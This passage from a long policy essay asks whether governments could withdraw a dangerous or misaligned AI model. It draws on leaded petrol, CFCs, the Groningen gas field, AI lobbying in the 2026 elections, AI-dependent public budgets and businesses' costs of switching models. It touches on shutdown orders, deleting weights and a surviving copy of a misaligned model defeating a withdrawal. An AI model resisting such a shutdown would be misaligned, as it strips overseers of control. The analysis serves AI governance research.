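Gunnar Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), argues that large, scattered groups win more often than Olson's theory predicts. They usually win through what Trumbull calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and sympathetic companies tie a policy to a public purpose that is hard to oppose. A narrow industry is less persuasive because everyone can see what it stands to gain and discounts its arguments. An AI company that objected to withdrawing its system would face the same suspicion,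 which gives it another reason to let its hospital customers make the objections.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied fights over corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. He concluded that business usually gets its way when the public isn't paying attention, because politicians then rely on managers' expertise and on lobbyists. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians start to worry about voters, and business loses much of this advantage. An emergency over a dangerous AI model would be front-page news, which should help the officials who want to switch it off. But public attention may fade before anyone decides whether to switch it back on.

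The coalition behind leaded petrol could not prevent a quick withdrawal in the 1920s, but it only had to wait for the withdrawal to be reversed. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, the new petrol additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Several cities and states quickly banned leaded petrol, and its maker, Ethyl, suspended sales in May 1925. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then studied garage workers and drivers for a few months, failed to detect the slow poisoning, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. Ethyl resumed sales, and Americans burned leaded petrol for another seventy years.

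The United States phased out leaded petrol after some powerful companies stopped wanting it. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, which lead ruins, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol on sale everywhere. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol without lead by processing it further or using other additives, for a few cents a gallon or less. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted lead content by about 90 percent in 1985, and sales of leaded petrol for ordinary cars ended in 1996.

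Substitutes mattered just as much for CFCs, the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the damage in 1974. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans four years later, because other propellants worked and many were cheaper. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators took longer. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont had been developing replacements, which it could sell at a higher price. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

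Under the Montreal Protocol, governments made exceptions where CFCs had no good substitute. Asthma patients could still buy inhalers that used CFCs, and the United States kept the most common kind on sale until the end of 2008, by which time replacements were available. An AI withdrawal order might need similar exceptions for a few hospitals or power companies, if the danger allowed any. The inhaler exceptions were tolerable because they did little damage to the ozone layer, but a single running copy of a misaligned model might be enough to defeat a withdrawal order.

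### What AI companies bought in the 2026 elections

AI companies now spend on politics much as Olson would expect. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that developers and a few rich individuals gave more than $180 million to allied political groups before November's midterm elections. The advocacy group compares this to the influence of "Big Oil".

Lobbying totals depend on who is counted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million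 from AI-related work for all clients in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That figure covers anyone who reported working on AI, so it may include some of the industry's opponents.

Unlike the oil industry, AI companies have put large sums into both sides of the argument over regulation. Most of the election money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light rules and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article published by the office of Ted Lieu, a California congressman. The rival Public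 First network wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic supports it but stipulated that its money should not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By late June, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections and opponents had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

By November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Anthropic takes in more than that in nine hours at its October rate of sales, so the industry could easily have afforded more. The table shows some of the main contests, with sums from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

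| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First about $15 million for Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI law; Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District, House | Leading the Future about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
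| Montana 1st District, House | Leading the Future about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Neither side got much for its money. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the donations to mock Graham as "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

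These defeats are easy to overinterpret. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so many of them might have lost even without AI companies' support. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with shaping some key races. But someone who votes against a nearby data centre may be thinking of noise and electricity bills, and may still use a chatbot every day.

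Claims of success need the same caution. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that the PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the two industries together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. About two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto.

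The industry may move to quieter methods. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who will owe it some goodwill even though it didn't change the result. Lobbying rose over the same period. Both the support for safe candidates and the lobbying fit Culpepper's account of where business is strongest. Barnett also says that companies could use their own models to sway public opinion, and cites one company that apparently funded an AI-written news site to discredit critics.

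### The professions on the other side

According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), AI also seems likely to challenge the interests of some of the most powerful groups in American politics, including lawyers, health care, education, finance and the media. Ball worries that a central AI regulator would give all of them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their members' work.

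In Olson's terms, these groups are already organised. A lawyer who could lose a career has far more than $200 at stake, and bar associations have members, money and experience. These groups could join the banks in the coalition that a withdrawal needs. Their members can also do some of the withdrawn system's work themselves, so a medical association that called for a switch-off could offer doctors to take over that work.

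But the professions mostly seek political protection for their own jobs. A rule that requires a lawyer to sign every contract doesn't stop a misaligned model, and the association that won the rule might be content to leave the model running. Many professionals also use AI themselves. A hospital's doctors might support a withdrawal while its managers, who have cut the scheduling staff, oppose it. The professions would be a weaker counterweight if AI replaced many of their members, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

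### Weeks instead of decades

Fossil fuels do their harm slowly, so there have been decades for a political response. With CFCs, thirteen years passed between the first warning and the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries took just over eight more to stop production. An emergency withdrawal of AI systems allows only a few weeks, which is too short for a campaigner like Ralph Nader to rouse the public or for threatened owners to build a lobby. Governments can move that fast. Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors offline within days of the 2011 Fukushima accident, although it already had a large anti-nuclear movement.

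Groups that exist before the emergency therefore matter most, and AI companies have far more lobbyists in place than the people who would be harmed. A larger danger would do little to change this, because even if each citizen in Olson's example stood to gain $20,000 instead of $200, a $50 donation would still be worth only a fifth of a cent to the giver. Fear and anger might lead people to act anyway, but probably after the decision.

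The public doesn't need to organise, though, if an official already has the power to order the withdrawal. In the climate fight, companies could win by blocking a bill at any one of many stages. To stop a withdrawal, they would have to persuade the official not to order it, or get a court or the president to intervene. A phone call to the White House would work faster than campaign donations, and Nvidia's case suggests that a fall in share prices may persuade the White House even if no company calls.

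Substitutes can also arrive sooner for AI. DuPont needed years to develop new refrigerants, while a software company can sometimes switch models in an afternoon. An order against one version or one vendor should therefore meet less resistance than climate policy has. An order against a whole class of systems would not have this advantage.

The evidence against an AI model would also be much newer. Scientists have studied carbon dioxide for more than a century, but the case against a model might rest on a few days of tests. The lead industry got its product back on the market by asking for proof of harm when little existed, and an AI developer could do the same. Few voters will follow the argument over whether a proposed fix works, but the developer's engineers and lawyers will attend every meeting about it.

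## Do public budgets that depend on AI tie officials' hands?

Governments often collect money from the industries they regulate. If taxes on AI paid for schools and pensions, a government that ordered a withdrawal would cut its own income, so it might hesitate even if no company lobbied against the order. Political scientists have studied this kind of dependence mostly in oil states, but they usually ask whether oil makes a government less answerable to its citizens, not whether the government would shut down a dangerous source of income. The history of a Dutch gas field gives more direct evidence on the second question.

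### What oil money does to governments

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in 1970, as Ross recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Mahdavy meant a state that receives large rents from foreigners, where a rent is income far above what it costs to earn. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes straight to the state and that only a few people produce it. A country that relied on taxes from a few AI laboratories would fit Beblawi's point that few people produce the money, but it would fit Mahdavy's definition only if the laboratories earned their money abroad.

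Ross looked at several ways oil might keep a government undemocratic. A government with oil income can tax people lightly, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in public spending. The government can also buy support with public money or pay for a larger security force. Finally, oil can make a country richer without the changes in education and work that tend to produce democracy.

Ross tested the overall claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that oil alone lowered democracy by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale in a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Taxes seemed to explain part of the result, because the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent when Ross accounted for governments' reliance on personal and corporate taxes.

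The effect was much weaker in richer countries. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. The countries most likely to earn a lot from AI are already rich, so these findings give little reason to expect AI money to undermine their democracies.

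Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, questioned whether oil had this effect anywhere. Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in unmeasured ways that could explain why they are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and followed each country over time. They found no sign that a country became less democratic as it came to rely on oil. A footnote in Ross's own article reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a similar method.

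Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. In the forty years before 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as countries with little or no oil, but afterwards they did so at less than half the rate.

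If Andersen and Ross are right, the size of an industry matters less than who collects its profits. AI companies and their investors still keep most of what AI earns, so governments today are more like those of oil-producing countries in the 1960s. High taxes on AI or large public shareholdings would make them more like the governments of those countries in the 1980s.

Even then, officials might stop a dangerous system. A government that doesn't need its voters' consent might protect its income whatever the harm, but it could also order a shutdown overnight. Saudi Arabia has often cut its oil production, though usually to raise the price.

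### How the Netherlands gave up its gas money

The Groningen gas field, discovered in 1959, was one of the largest in the world. Over sixty years it earned the Dutch state about €363 billion, while Shell and ExxonMobil made profits of €66 billion, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Interests of the people of Groningen structurally ignored during gas extraction* (2023). The two companies jointly owned the field's operator, NAM. Politicians grew used to the money, and in 1981 parties trying to form a government agreed to sell an extra 4 billion cubic metres of gas to pay for their plans.

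*Groningers before Gas*, the report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, describes how NAM and the government responded to earthquakes around the gas field. After an earthquake near Assen in 1986, a local geographer blamed the gas extraction, and a NAM spokesman dismissed this as a fairy tale. NAM accepted the connection in 1993, but it and the government assumed for years afterwards that the earthquakes could cause only minor damage. In August 2012 a stronger earthquake struck the village of Huizinge. The mining regulator concluded that even stronger ones were possible, and in January 2013 it urged the government to cut production as far and as fast as it realistically could.

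Instead, production rose that year to 54 billion cubic metres, well above previous years. GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, noticed in May that a cold spring had raised demand, and told the economics ministry it could still hold production down. Civil servants told it to carry on. GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, later gave the company ten out of ten for its sales.

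In 2014 the economics minister, Henk Kamp, proposed a cap of 40 billion cubic metres on gas extraction to protect people from earthquakes. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, wrote to him that even a gradual reduction was "an enormous loss for the budget", and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. The winter was then mild, and people used less gas. Kamp reminded GasTerra that the budget needed the planned revenue, and GasTerra treated the cap as a sales target, looking for more customers to reach it.

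Ministers also argued that less gas from Groningen could leave people without heating. The inquiry calls this argument a "smokescreen", because the government could have done more to replace the gas. Dutch boilers needed gas of a particular quality, but adding nitrogen to other gas could make it suitable. In November 2012, GasTerra told the economics ministry that 20 billion cubic metres a year could be converted this way, but civil servants didn't tell the minister. The oil companies lobbied against a new nitrogen plant that would have converted more, and in 2016 the government left the decision on the €500 million plant to the next cabinet.

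The heads of the regulator testified that they would have stopped production at a smaller field immediately after earthquakes that strong, but couldn't do so at Groningen because so many homes relied on its gas. A finance ministry that relied on AI could cause the same problem by declining to pay for backup systems that might never be needed. If the AI model then proved dangerous, the country would be unable to manage without it, partly because of the ministry's own decision.

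Courts did much to end the delay. In 2015 the highest administrative court annulled the government's decisions on how much gas to extract, and in 2017 another court called for an investigation into whether NAM was criminally liable. The inquiry found that Shell and ExxonMobil accepted large cuts only after this. Within three months of another strong earthquake in January 2018, the cabinet decided to end production by 2030. After a further strong earthquake in 2019, it brought the date forward to 2022 but kept a reserve for extremely cold winters.

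By the time of the 2018 decision, the state had much less to lose. Its revenue from natural gas had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, and the economy had recovered. Ministers also expected stopping extraction to save money, because fewer houses would need strengthening against earthquakes. The inquiry concludes that financial arguments still weighed heavily in 2018 but were no longer decisive.

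Normal production at Groningen ended in October 2023 (Reuters, *Dutch Senate Approves Law to Permanently Close Shell, Exxon-Operated Groningen Gas Field*), more than ten years after the regulator's warning. The following January, the government restarted the field for two days during a cold snap, and campaigners complained, according to DutchNews.nl's *Senate votes to end gas drilling in Groningen this year* (2024). The Senate approved permanent closure in April 2024. About 450 billion cubic metres of gas will probably stay in the ground, one and a half times what the European Union used in 2023, according to an estimate in Natural Gas World's *From the editor* (2024).

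Up to 2018, this history supports the view that public revenue delays a withdrawal, but later events count against it. Gas prices reached record levels in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Dutch government could have earned a great deal of money by reopening the field fully. It kept production close to the minimum. That October, an ExxonMobil representative told the inquiry that it was a great pity to leave such valuable gas behind. By then the government had learned to manage without the money, and reopening the field would have meant breaking a promise to people whose houses had cracked.

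The delay had other causes besides money. The earthquakes were small and scattered over decades, and most Dutch people lived far from them. People repeatedly told the committee that the government would have acted sooner if the earthquakes had struck the crowded west, around Amsterdam and The Hague. A government might therefore respond faster to an AI emergency that threatened ministers as much as anyone else.

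Pressure to restart can also continue after the decision to stop. Garicano (2026), in *The Dutch are filling gas wells with cement*, argues that the government is destroying idle wells purely to prevent a later government from using them again. Nieuws.nl's *Noorden vraagt JA21 af te zien van wet over openhouden gasputten* (2026) reports that in October 2026, two and a half years after the closure law, Groningen and its neighbours in northern Drenthe were still asking JA21, a right-wing party, to drop a bill that would keep part of the gas field as a reserve. For AI, the nearest equivalent to destroying the wells would be deleting a model's weights, which would stop a later government from bringing the model back unless someone had kept a copy. But officials with only a few days of evidence may find it easier to order a stop that they can undo.

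### How much governments rely on AI today

In 2013 gas supplied about 5 percent of Dutch government revenue, a much smaller share than in the early 1980s. Even that share was enough to delay a response to a known danger for several years, which makes it a useful benchmark for public budgets that depend on AI.

California may be the American state with the most to lose. It taxes gains on shares at the same rates as wages, and the top 1 percent of earners pay roughly two-fifths of its income tax. Many of them work for technology companies that pay them partly in shares. After the dot-com bubble burst, the state's income tax revenue fell by about a quarter in one year, from roughly $45 billion to $33 billion. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature, reported that enthusiasm for AI was lifting income tax receipts but still projected a deficit of nearly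 $18 billion. The state constitution sends much of any extra revenue to schools and reserves, which committed most of the gain before legislators could debate it.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Fear of losing tax revenue could explain his choice, but so could lobbying by the companies or doubts about the first bill. California's tax revenue depends on high share prices, so withdrawing one version of a model would cost the state little unless it alarmed investors.

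Taiwan and South Korea earn money from AI further up the supply chain, by selling hardware. Taiwan's exports grew by about 35 percent in 2025, largely because of demand for AI chips and servers. Chips of all kinds made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports that year. Both governments need data-centre owners to keep buying hardware, but they care little which company's models run on it. Neither could stop the United States from ordering the withdrawal of an American model, though both would have reason to protest a ban on all models.

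South Korea has already had a sudden loss of tax revenue from chips. When memory-chip prices slumped in 2023, Samsung Electronics made so little money at home that it owed no corporate tax for the year. The government's corporate tax receipts fell by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and it used money from other public funds and cut some planned spending. That was painful, but it suggests that a rich country can cope with such a loss for a year or two.

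The US government now has a more direct stake in the industry. In August 2025 it converted grants and other promised money, worth $8.9 billion, into almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. By November 2026 President Trump was considering stakes in AI companies too, according to the headline of Kyrylenko's article. Federal revenue is about $5 trillion a year, so the government would need enormous holdings before it depended on them to pay its bills. But a fall in share prices is visible within minutes, while a fall in tax receipts takes months to appear. A president who had boasted about the government's profit on its shares would probably dislike ordering a shutdown that wiped it out.

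A government can relax a safety restriction in return for a small payment, even when it has plenty of other income. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of certain AI chips made by Nvidia and AMD, on national security grounds. In August it agreed to license those sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, though officials also gave other reasons, including the benefit of keeping Chinese companies reliant on American chips.

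### Whether taxing AI would deepen the dependence

If AI replaces many workers, governments will collect less income tax and will have to replace that revenue. AI itself is the obvious source, so some people worry that governments would come to depend on it for money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, share Drago and Laine's fear that such governments would stop looking after their citizens. They exaggerate, however, when they say that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

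Irwin and colleagues nevertheless want governments to tax AI, and to pass the law early, while governments still need their citizens. They propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, set as a percentage of the price the provider charges. Only final consumers would pay, so a company that bought AI to make its own products would be exempt. The tax would apply where people use a model, so a country with no AI companies of its own could still collect it. The rate could stay low or at zero until AI companies' profits became very large.

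Passing the law early would not remove the dependence, because a successful token tax would itself make the budget rely on AI. It would also give many more countries a reason to want people to keep using AI. But a government that withdrew one model would lose little token tax revenue if people switched to a rival, because the tax would apply there too. It would lose all of it only by banning every model.

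The system for collecting the tax could even make a withdrawal easier. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies count the tokens each AI company sells and report the total to the government. They also suggest registering advanced chips, to catch companies that run their own copies of a model. A government with those records would know much better where a dangerous model was running. But at present the only reliable way to check the count is to inspect the AI company's systems, and companies would resist that. The United States might also retaliate against the tax, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services.

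*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) examines how large the dependence could become by estimating how productive AI would have to be for the US government to fund a universal benefit worth 11 percent of GDP from AI profits. If the government captured about 15 percent of those profits, AI would have to do the tasks it can automate five to seven times as productively as today's automation does. If the government captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough. Going from a third to all of the profits, by nationalising the companies, would lower the requirement by less than going from 15 percent to a third. The required productivity rises with the size of the benefit to the power of 0.66, so halving the benefit lowers the requirement by a little over a third.

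A benefit of that size would be almost five times as large, relative to the economy, as Dutch gas revenue was in 2013. Anyone who received it would have a reason to oppose a permanent ban on AI. A short withdrawal would be much easier to afford, because three weeks of payments would come to about 0.6 percent of GDP, which the US government could borrow. So even extreme dependence on AI revenue need not prevent an emergency withdrawal, as long as officials believed that it would be short or that other revenue could eventually replace the loss.

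Nayebi also finds that a market with few AI companies can lock customers into depending on them, but produces more profit for the government to capture. A finance ministry might therefore resist efforts to increase competition. That would be bad for safety, because customers would have fewer substitutes if the government had to withdraw a model.

Norway puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, so the government could keep spending if oil production stopped. The Dutch spent most of their gas money as it came in. A government could save its AI revenue as Norway saves its oil income, but it would have to choose the investments carefully. Nvidia and Microsoft are among the Norwegian fund's largest holdings, so a similar fund would lose value in the same crisis that cut off the AI revenue.

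### Loudoun County needs tenants

The governments that rely most heavily on the industry are local. Loudoun County in Virginia, near Washington, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission calculated in 2024 that they supplied 31 percent of the county's revenue. The county's own figure for its main fund is closer to 40 percent. Either share is several times what gas supplied to the Dutch government at any point in the 2010s. The money has allowed Loudoun to cut its tax rate on homes by about a third since 2012, although rising house prices also helped.

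Loudoun taxes land, buildings and equipment, not the use of AI. The annual tax on a server depends on its purchase price and age, so the owner would owe the same amount whether it was running a chatbot, storing bank records or sitting idle. Switching off a model for three weeks would therefore cost the county nothing. Loudoun was full of data centres before ChatGPT existed, and could fill many of its buildings with non-AI work again.

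The county needs its tenants to keep buying new machines. Loudoun charges roughly $4 for every $100 of assessed value, and assesses a new server at about half its original cost and a five-year-old one at about a tenth. At those rates, a company that installs $1 billion of servers pays $20 million in the first year but, if it never replaces them, only $4 million in the fifth. A ban on every general-purpose model would not affect this year's budget, but it would then cause a shortfall that grew for several years.

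The Virginia commission found that building a typical data centre takes about 1,500 workers at the busiest stage, over a year or more, but running it takes only about 50. Construction unions therefore have a much stronger interest in new data centres than in finished ones. Their members would lose little if one model were withdrawn, but many would lose their jobs if an order made investors cancel data centre projects.

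State governments often give up much of the tax they could collect from data centres. Virginia exempts most data centre equipment from sales tax, which cost the state and its local governments $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The state collects income tax from the people who build and run the data centres, but its budget depends on the industry far less than Loudoun's does. The exemption mainly increases the companies' own stake in the arrangement.

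The promise of tax revenue from data centres often fails to win people over. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting applications for data centres for a year. By February 2026 legislators in at least six states, including New York, Georgia and Virginia, had proposed a pause on building new ones. These actions, like the votes against data centres in November's ballot measures, are weak evidence about withdrawal because they leave existing data centres alone, and it is much harder to find a community that has closed a data centre whose taxes it was already spending.

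### Officials who dislike the money they depend on

Loudoun's elected supervisors have become less friendly to data centres as residents have complained. In March 2025 they ended the automatic approval that many projects had received, so each new one now needs the board's consent. They did not try to remove the existing ones. The county got 35 percent of its money from data centres and 40 percent from taxes on homes. Replacing the data centres' share would mean nearly doubling the tax on homes, which even a supervisor opposed to data centres would hesitate to vote for.

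The same problem can arise between departments. Kamp first proposed a lower cap on gas production in 2014, but he needed the agreement of a finance minister who was responsible for the whole budget. Every department had already received its share of the expected money, so a safety measure in one province threatened spending everywhere else. A government could reduce this pressure by keeping a reserve that could replace several months of AI revenue, or by letting a safety regulator order a short suspension without the finance ministry's approval.

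How strongly the money binds officials also depends on how the government collects it, as the table shows.

| Source of public money | If one model is off for three weeks | If every general-purpose model is off for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on technology shares, as in California | Little change, unless share prices fall generally | A large loss, perhaps on the scale of the dot-com crash |
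| Taxes on chipmakers, as in South Korea | Almost no change, since buyers order chips months ahead | A large loss as buyers cancel orders |
| Government shares in an AI developer | An immediate fall in their value, which may recover | Possibly the loss of the whole investment |
| A token tax | Little change if users switch to another model | The loss of all the revenue |
| Property tax on data centres, as in Loudoun | No change | Little change at first, then a growing loss as owners stop replacing servers |

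The governments whose budgets depend most on AI generally wouldn't be the ones deciding whether to withdraw it. Loudoun can't order a model out of use anywhere in the country or overrule a federal order to do so. It could complain to its members of Congress, but it would have little reason to if the suspension were short. The US government could give the order, and it currently gets only a small part of its revenue from AI. The federal budget would therefore be a weak excuse for refusing, though a president might still refuse because of what a shutdown would do to share prices or hospitals.

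## Do businesses, employers and users defend the AI they rely on?

Hospitals and other well-liked customers may be the AI industry's most useful allies, but unlike developers, they can switch to another model. Whether they switch or lobby to keep the system they have depends on how much of their business is built around it and what else they could buy.

### How a business comes to depend on a model

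A company that reads claims for insurers might spend months adjusting its prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to do, until the model makes few mistakes. Another model will respond somewhat differently to the same prompts, so switching means testing everything again. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, advises businesses to list every process that names one particular model and to test a fallback before they need it. Some may find that they depend on a model they never bought, because a supplier built its product on it.

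The company then signs contracts that assume the model will remain available. Suppose it promises to process each claim for $2, when paying a person would cost $6. Without the model, it must lose at least $4 on every claim or break its contracts. Falling AI prices encourage firms to make more of these commitments. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price of AI fell 21 percent in a month for business customers of the payments company Ramp.

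Staff take the longest to replace. A start-up that has always used AI has no former staff to call back, but few established employers are in that position yet. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes Census Bureau figures from last winter in which 95.7 percent of American businesses said AI had not changed their headcount over the previous six months, and only 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. These answers don't count people a firm decided not to hire. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens 2026) finds that business use of AI falls sharply at weekends, which suggests that people still direct most of it. Those people could presumably do some of the work themselves, but more slowly.

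### How many firms rely on AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the estimates cover different groups and count different things. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses of every size. Its autumn results appear in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Ramp counts payments by its own customers, which misses free tools. The consultancy McKinsey surveys people at companies around the world, many of which are very large. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in four rich countries for *Firm Data on AI*.

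| What the figure counts | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past two weeks | All US businesses, 21 September to 4 October 2026 (Kent Applied) | 24.6% |
| Used AI in the past two weeks | US firms with at least 250 staff, average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 (Willison) | 40.7% |
| Paid for an AI product that month | Ramp's US customers, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 56.8% |
| Actively use AI | Nearly 6,000 executives, published February 2026 (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% |
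| Regularly use AI in at least one part of the business | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May to June 2026 (McKinsey, in Benaich) | Nearly 90% |

Many of these firms could lose AI without much trouble. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten had seen no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of American businesses with AI used it in three or fewer functions, such as sales. Both surveys are at least ten months old, so firms probably rely on AI more now.

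According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of them are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. The median firm in that top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee on AI each month, while the median firm overall spends $16.32. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI. These businesses would most want to reverse a withdrawal, and their investors could help organise them.

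Many businesses already pay more than one AI vendor. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both. Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent paid both early in the year. Large companies spread their work more widely. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 large companies and found that 81 percent were using or testing at least three families of models. A venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI ran the survey, and it didn't choose the companies at random.

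A company that pays two AI vendors may still be unable to move work from one to the other. A marketing manager quoted in exchange4media's *Anthropic restrictions expose a new risk* calls most companies "model-polygamous, not model-portable". Specialists disagree about how hard switching is. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) describes switching costs as minimal and reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. Wang and colleagues think the costs are rising. Both could be right, since an office can replace a chatbot subscription in an afternoon, while the claims company would have months of prompts to rework.

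### Switching or lobbying

Suppose the government suspends the claims company's model for ten weeks, and each week without AI costs the company $100,000 (all the numbers here are invented). Moving to another vendor would take one week and cost $150,000. The new model would be slightly worse, which would cost $5,000 a week for the other nine weeks. Alternatively, the company could spend $50,000 on lobbying, which would add 20 percentage points to the chance that the government lifts the order after two weeks.

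| Response | Expected cost if the order covers one vendor | Expected cost if the order covers every model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Lobby | $890,000 | $890,000 |
| Switch | $295,000 | Not possible |
| Switch and lobby | $337,000 | Not possible |

If the order covers one vendor, the company switches to another and has almost no reason to lobby. Getting its old model back eight weeks early would save it only $40,000, so a $50,000 campaign would lose money even if it were certain to work. If the order covers every model, getting them back early would save $800,000, and lobbying pays if it raises the chance of success by more than 6.25 percentage points. Few companies could raise it that much alone, but a trade association might.

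The result changes if lobbying is cheap. Signing a letter that someone else has written might cost $500 in staff time and raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A company that had already switched would sign if the new model left it more than $6,250 a week worse off. Even firms that accept a withdrawal may ask the government to delay it, since a week's notice would let the claims company switch without a gap and save $100,000. In an emergency, a week's delay could be dangerous.

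Customers lobbied in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's export-control order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter against the order within two days. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's older models still worked, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Forrester therefore doubts that most businesses suffered much. But the executives considered the missing models the best available for finding security flaws, and they had little to lose by signing. They also said there was no real risk to justify the order, so their letter doesn't show what they would do about a model they believed was dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls at the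 end of June after working with Anthropic. It is unclear whether the letter helped.

Withdrawing one version should therefore produce complaints and a few letters, unless that version does something no other model can. If a government drops a vendor, most customers will move to another, and the loudest objections will come in the first week or two. A ban on one type of use doesn't affect most businesses but may ruin the few that sell it, and those few will fight hard because changing vendors doesn't help them. An order against a whole class of systems gives every customer a reason to lobby at the same time. But such an order would hurt competing firms equally, so fewer of them would fear losing customers to a rival that still had AI.

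### Start-ups in California and manufacturers in Brussels

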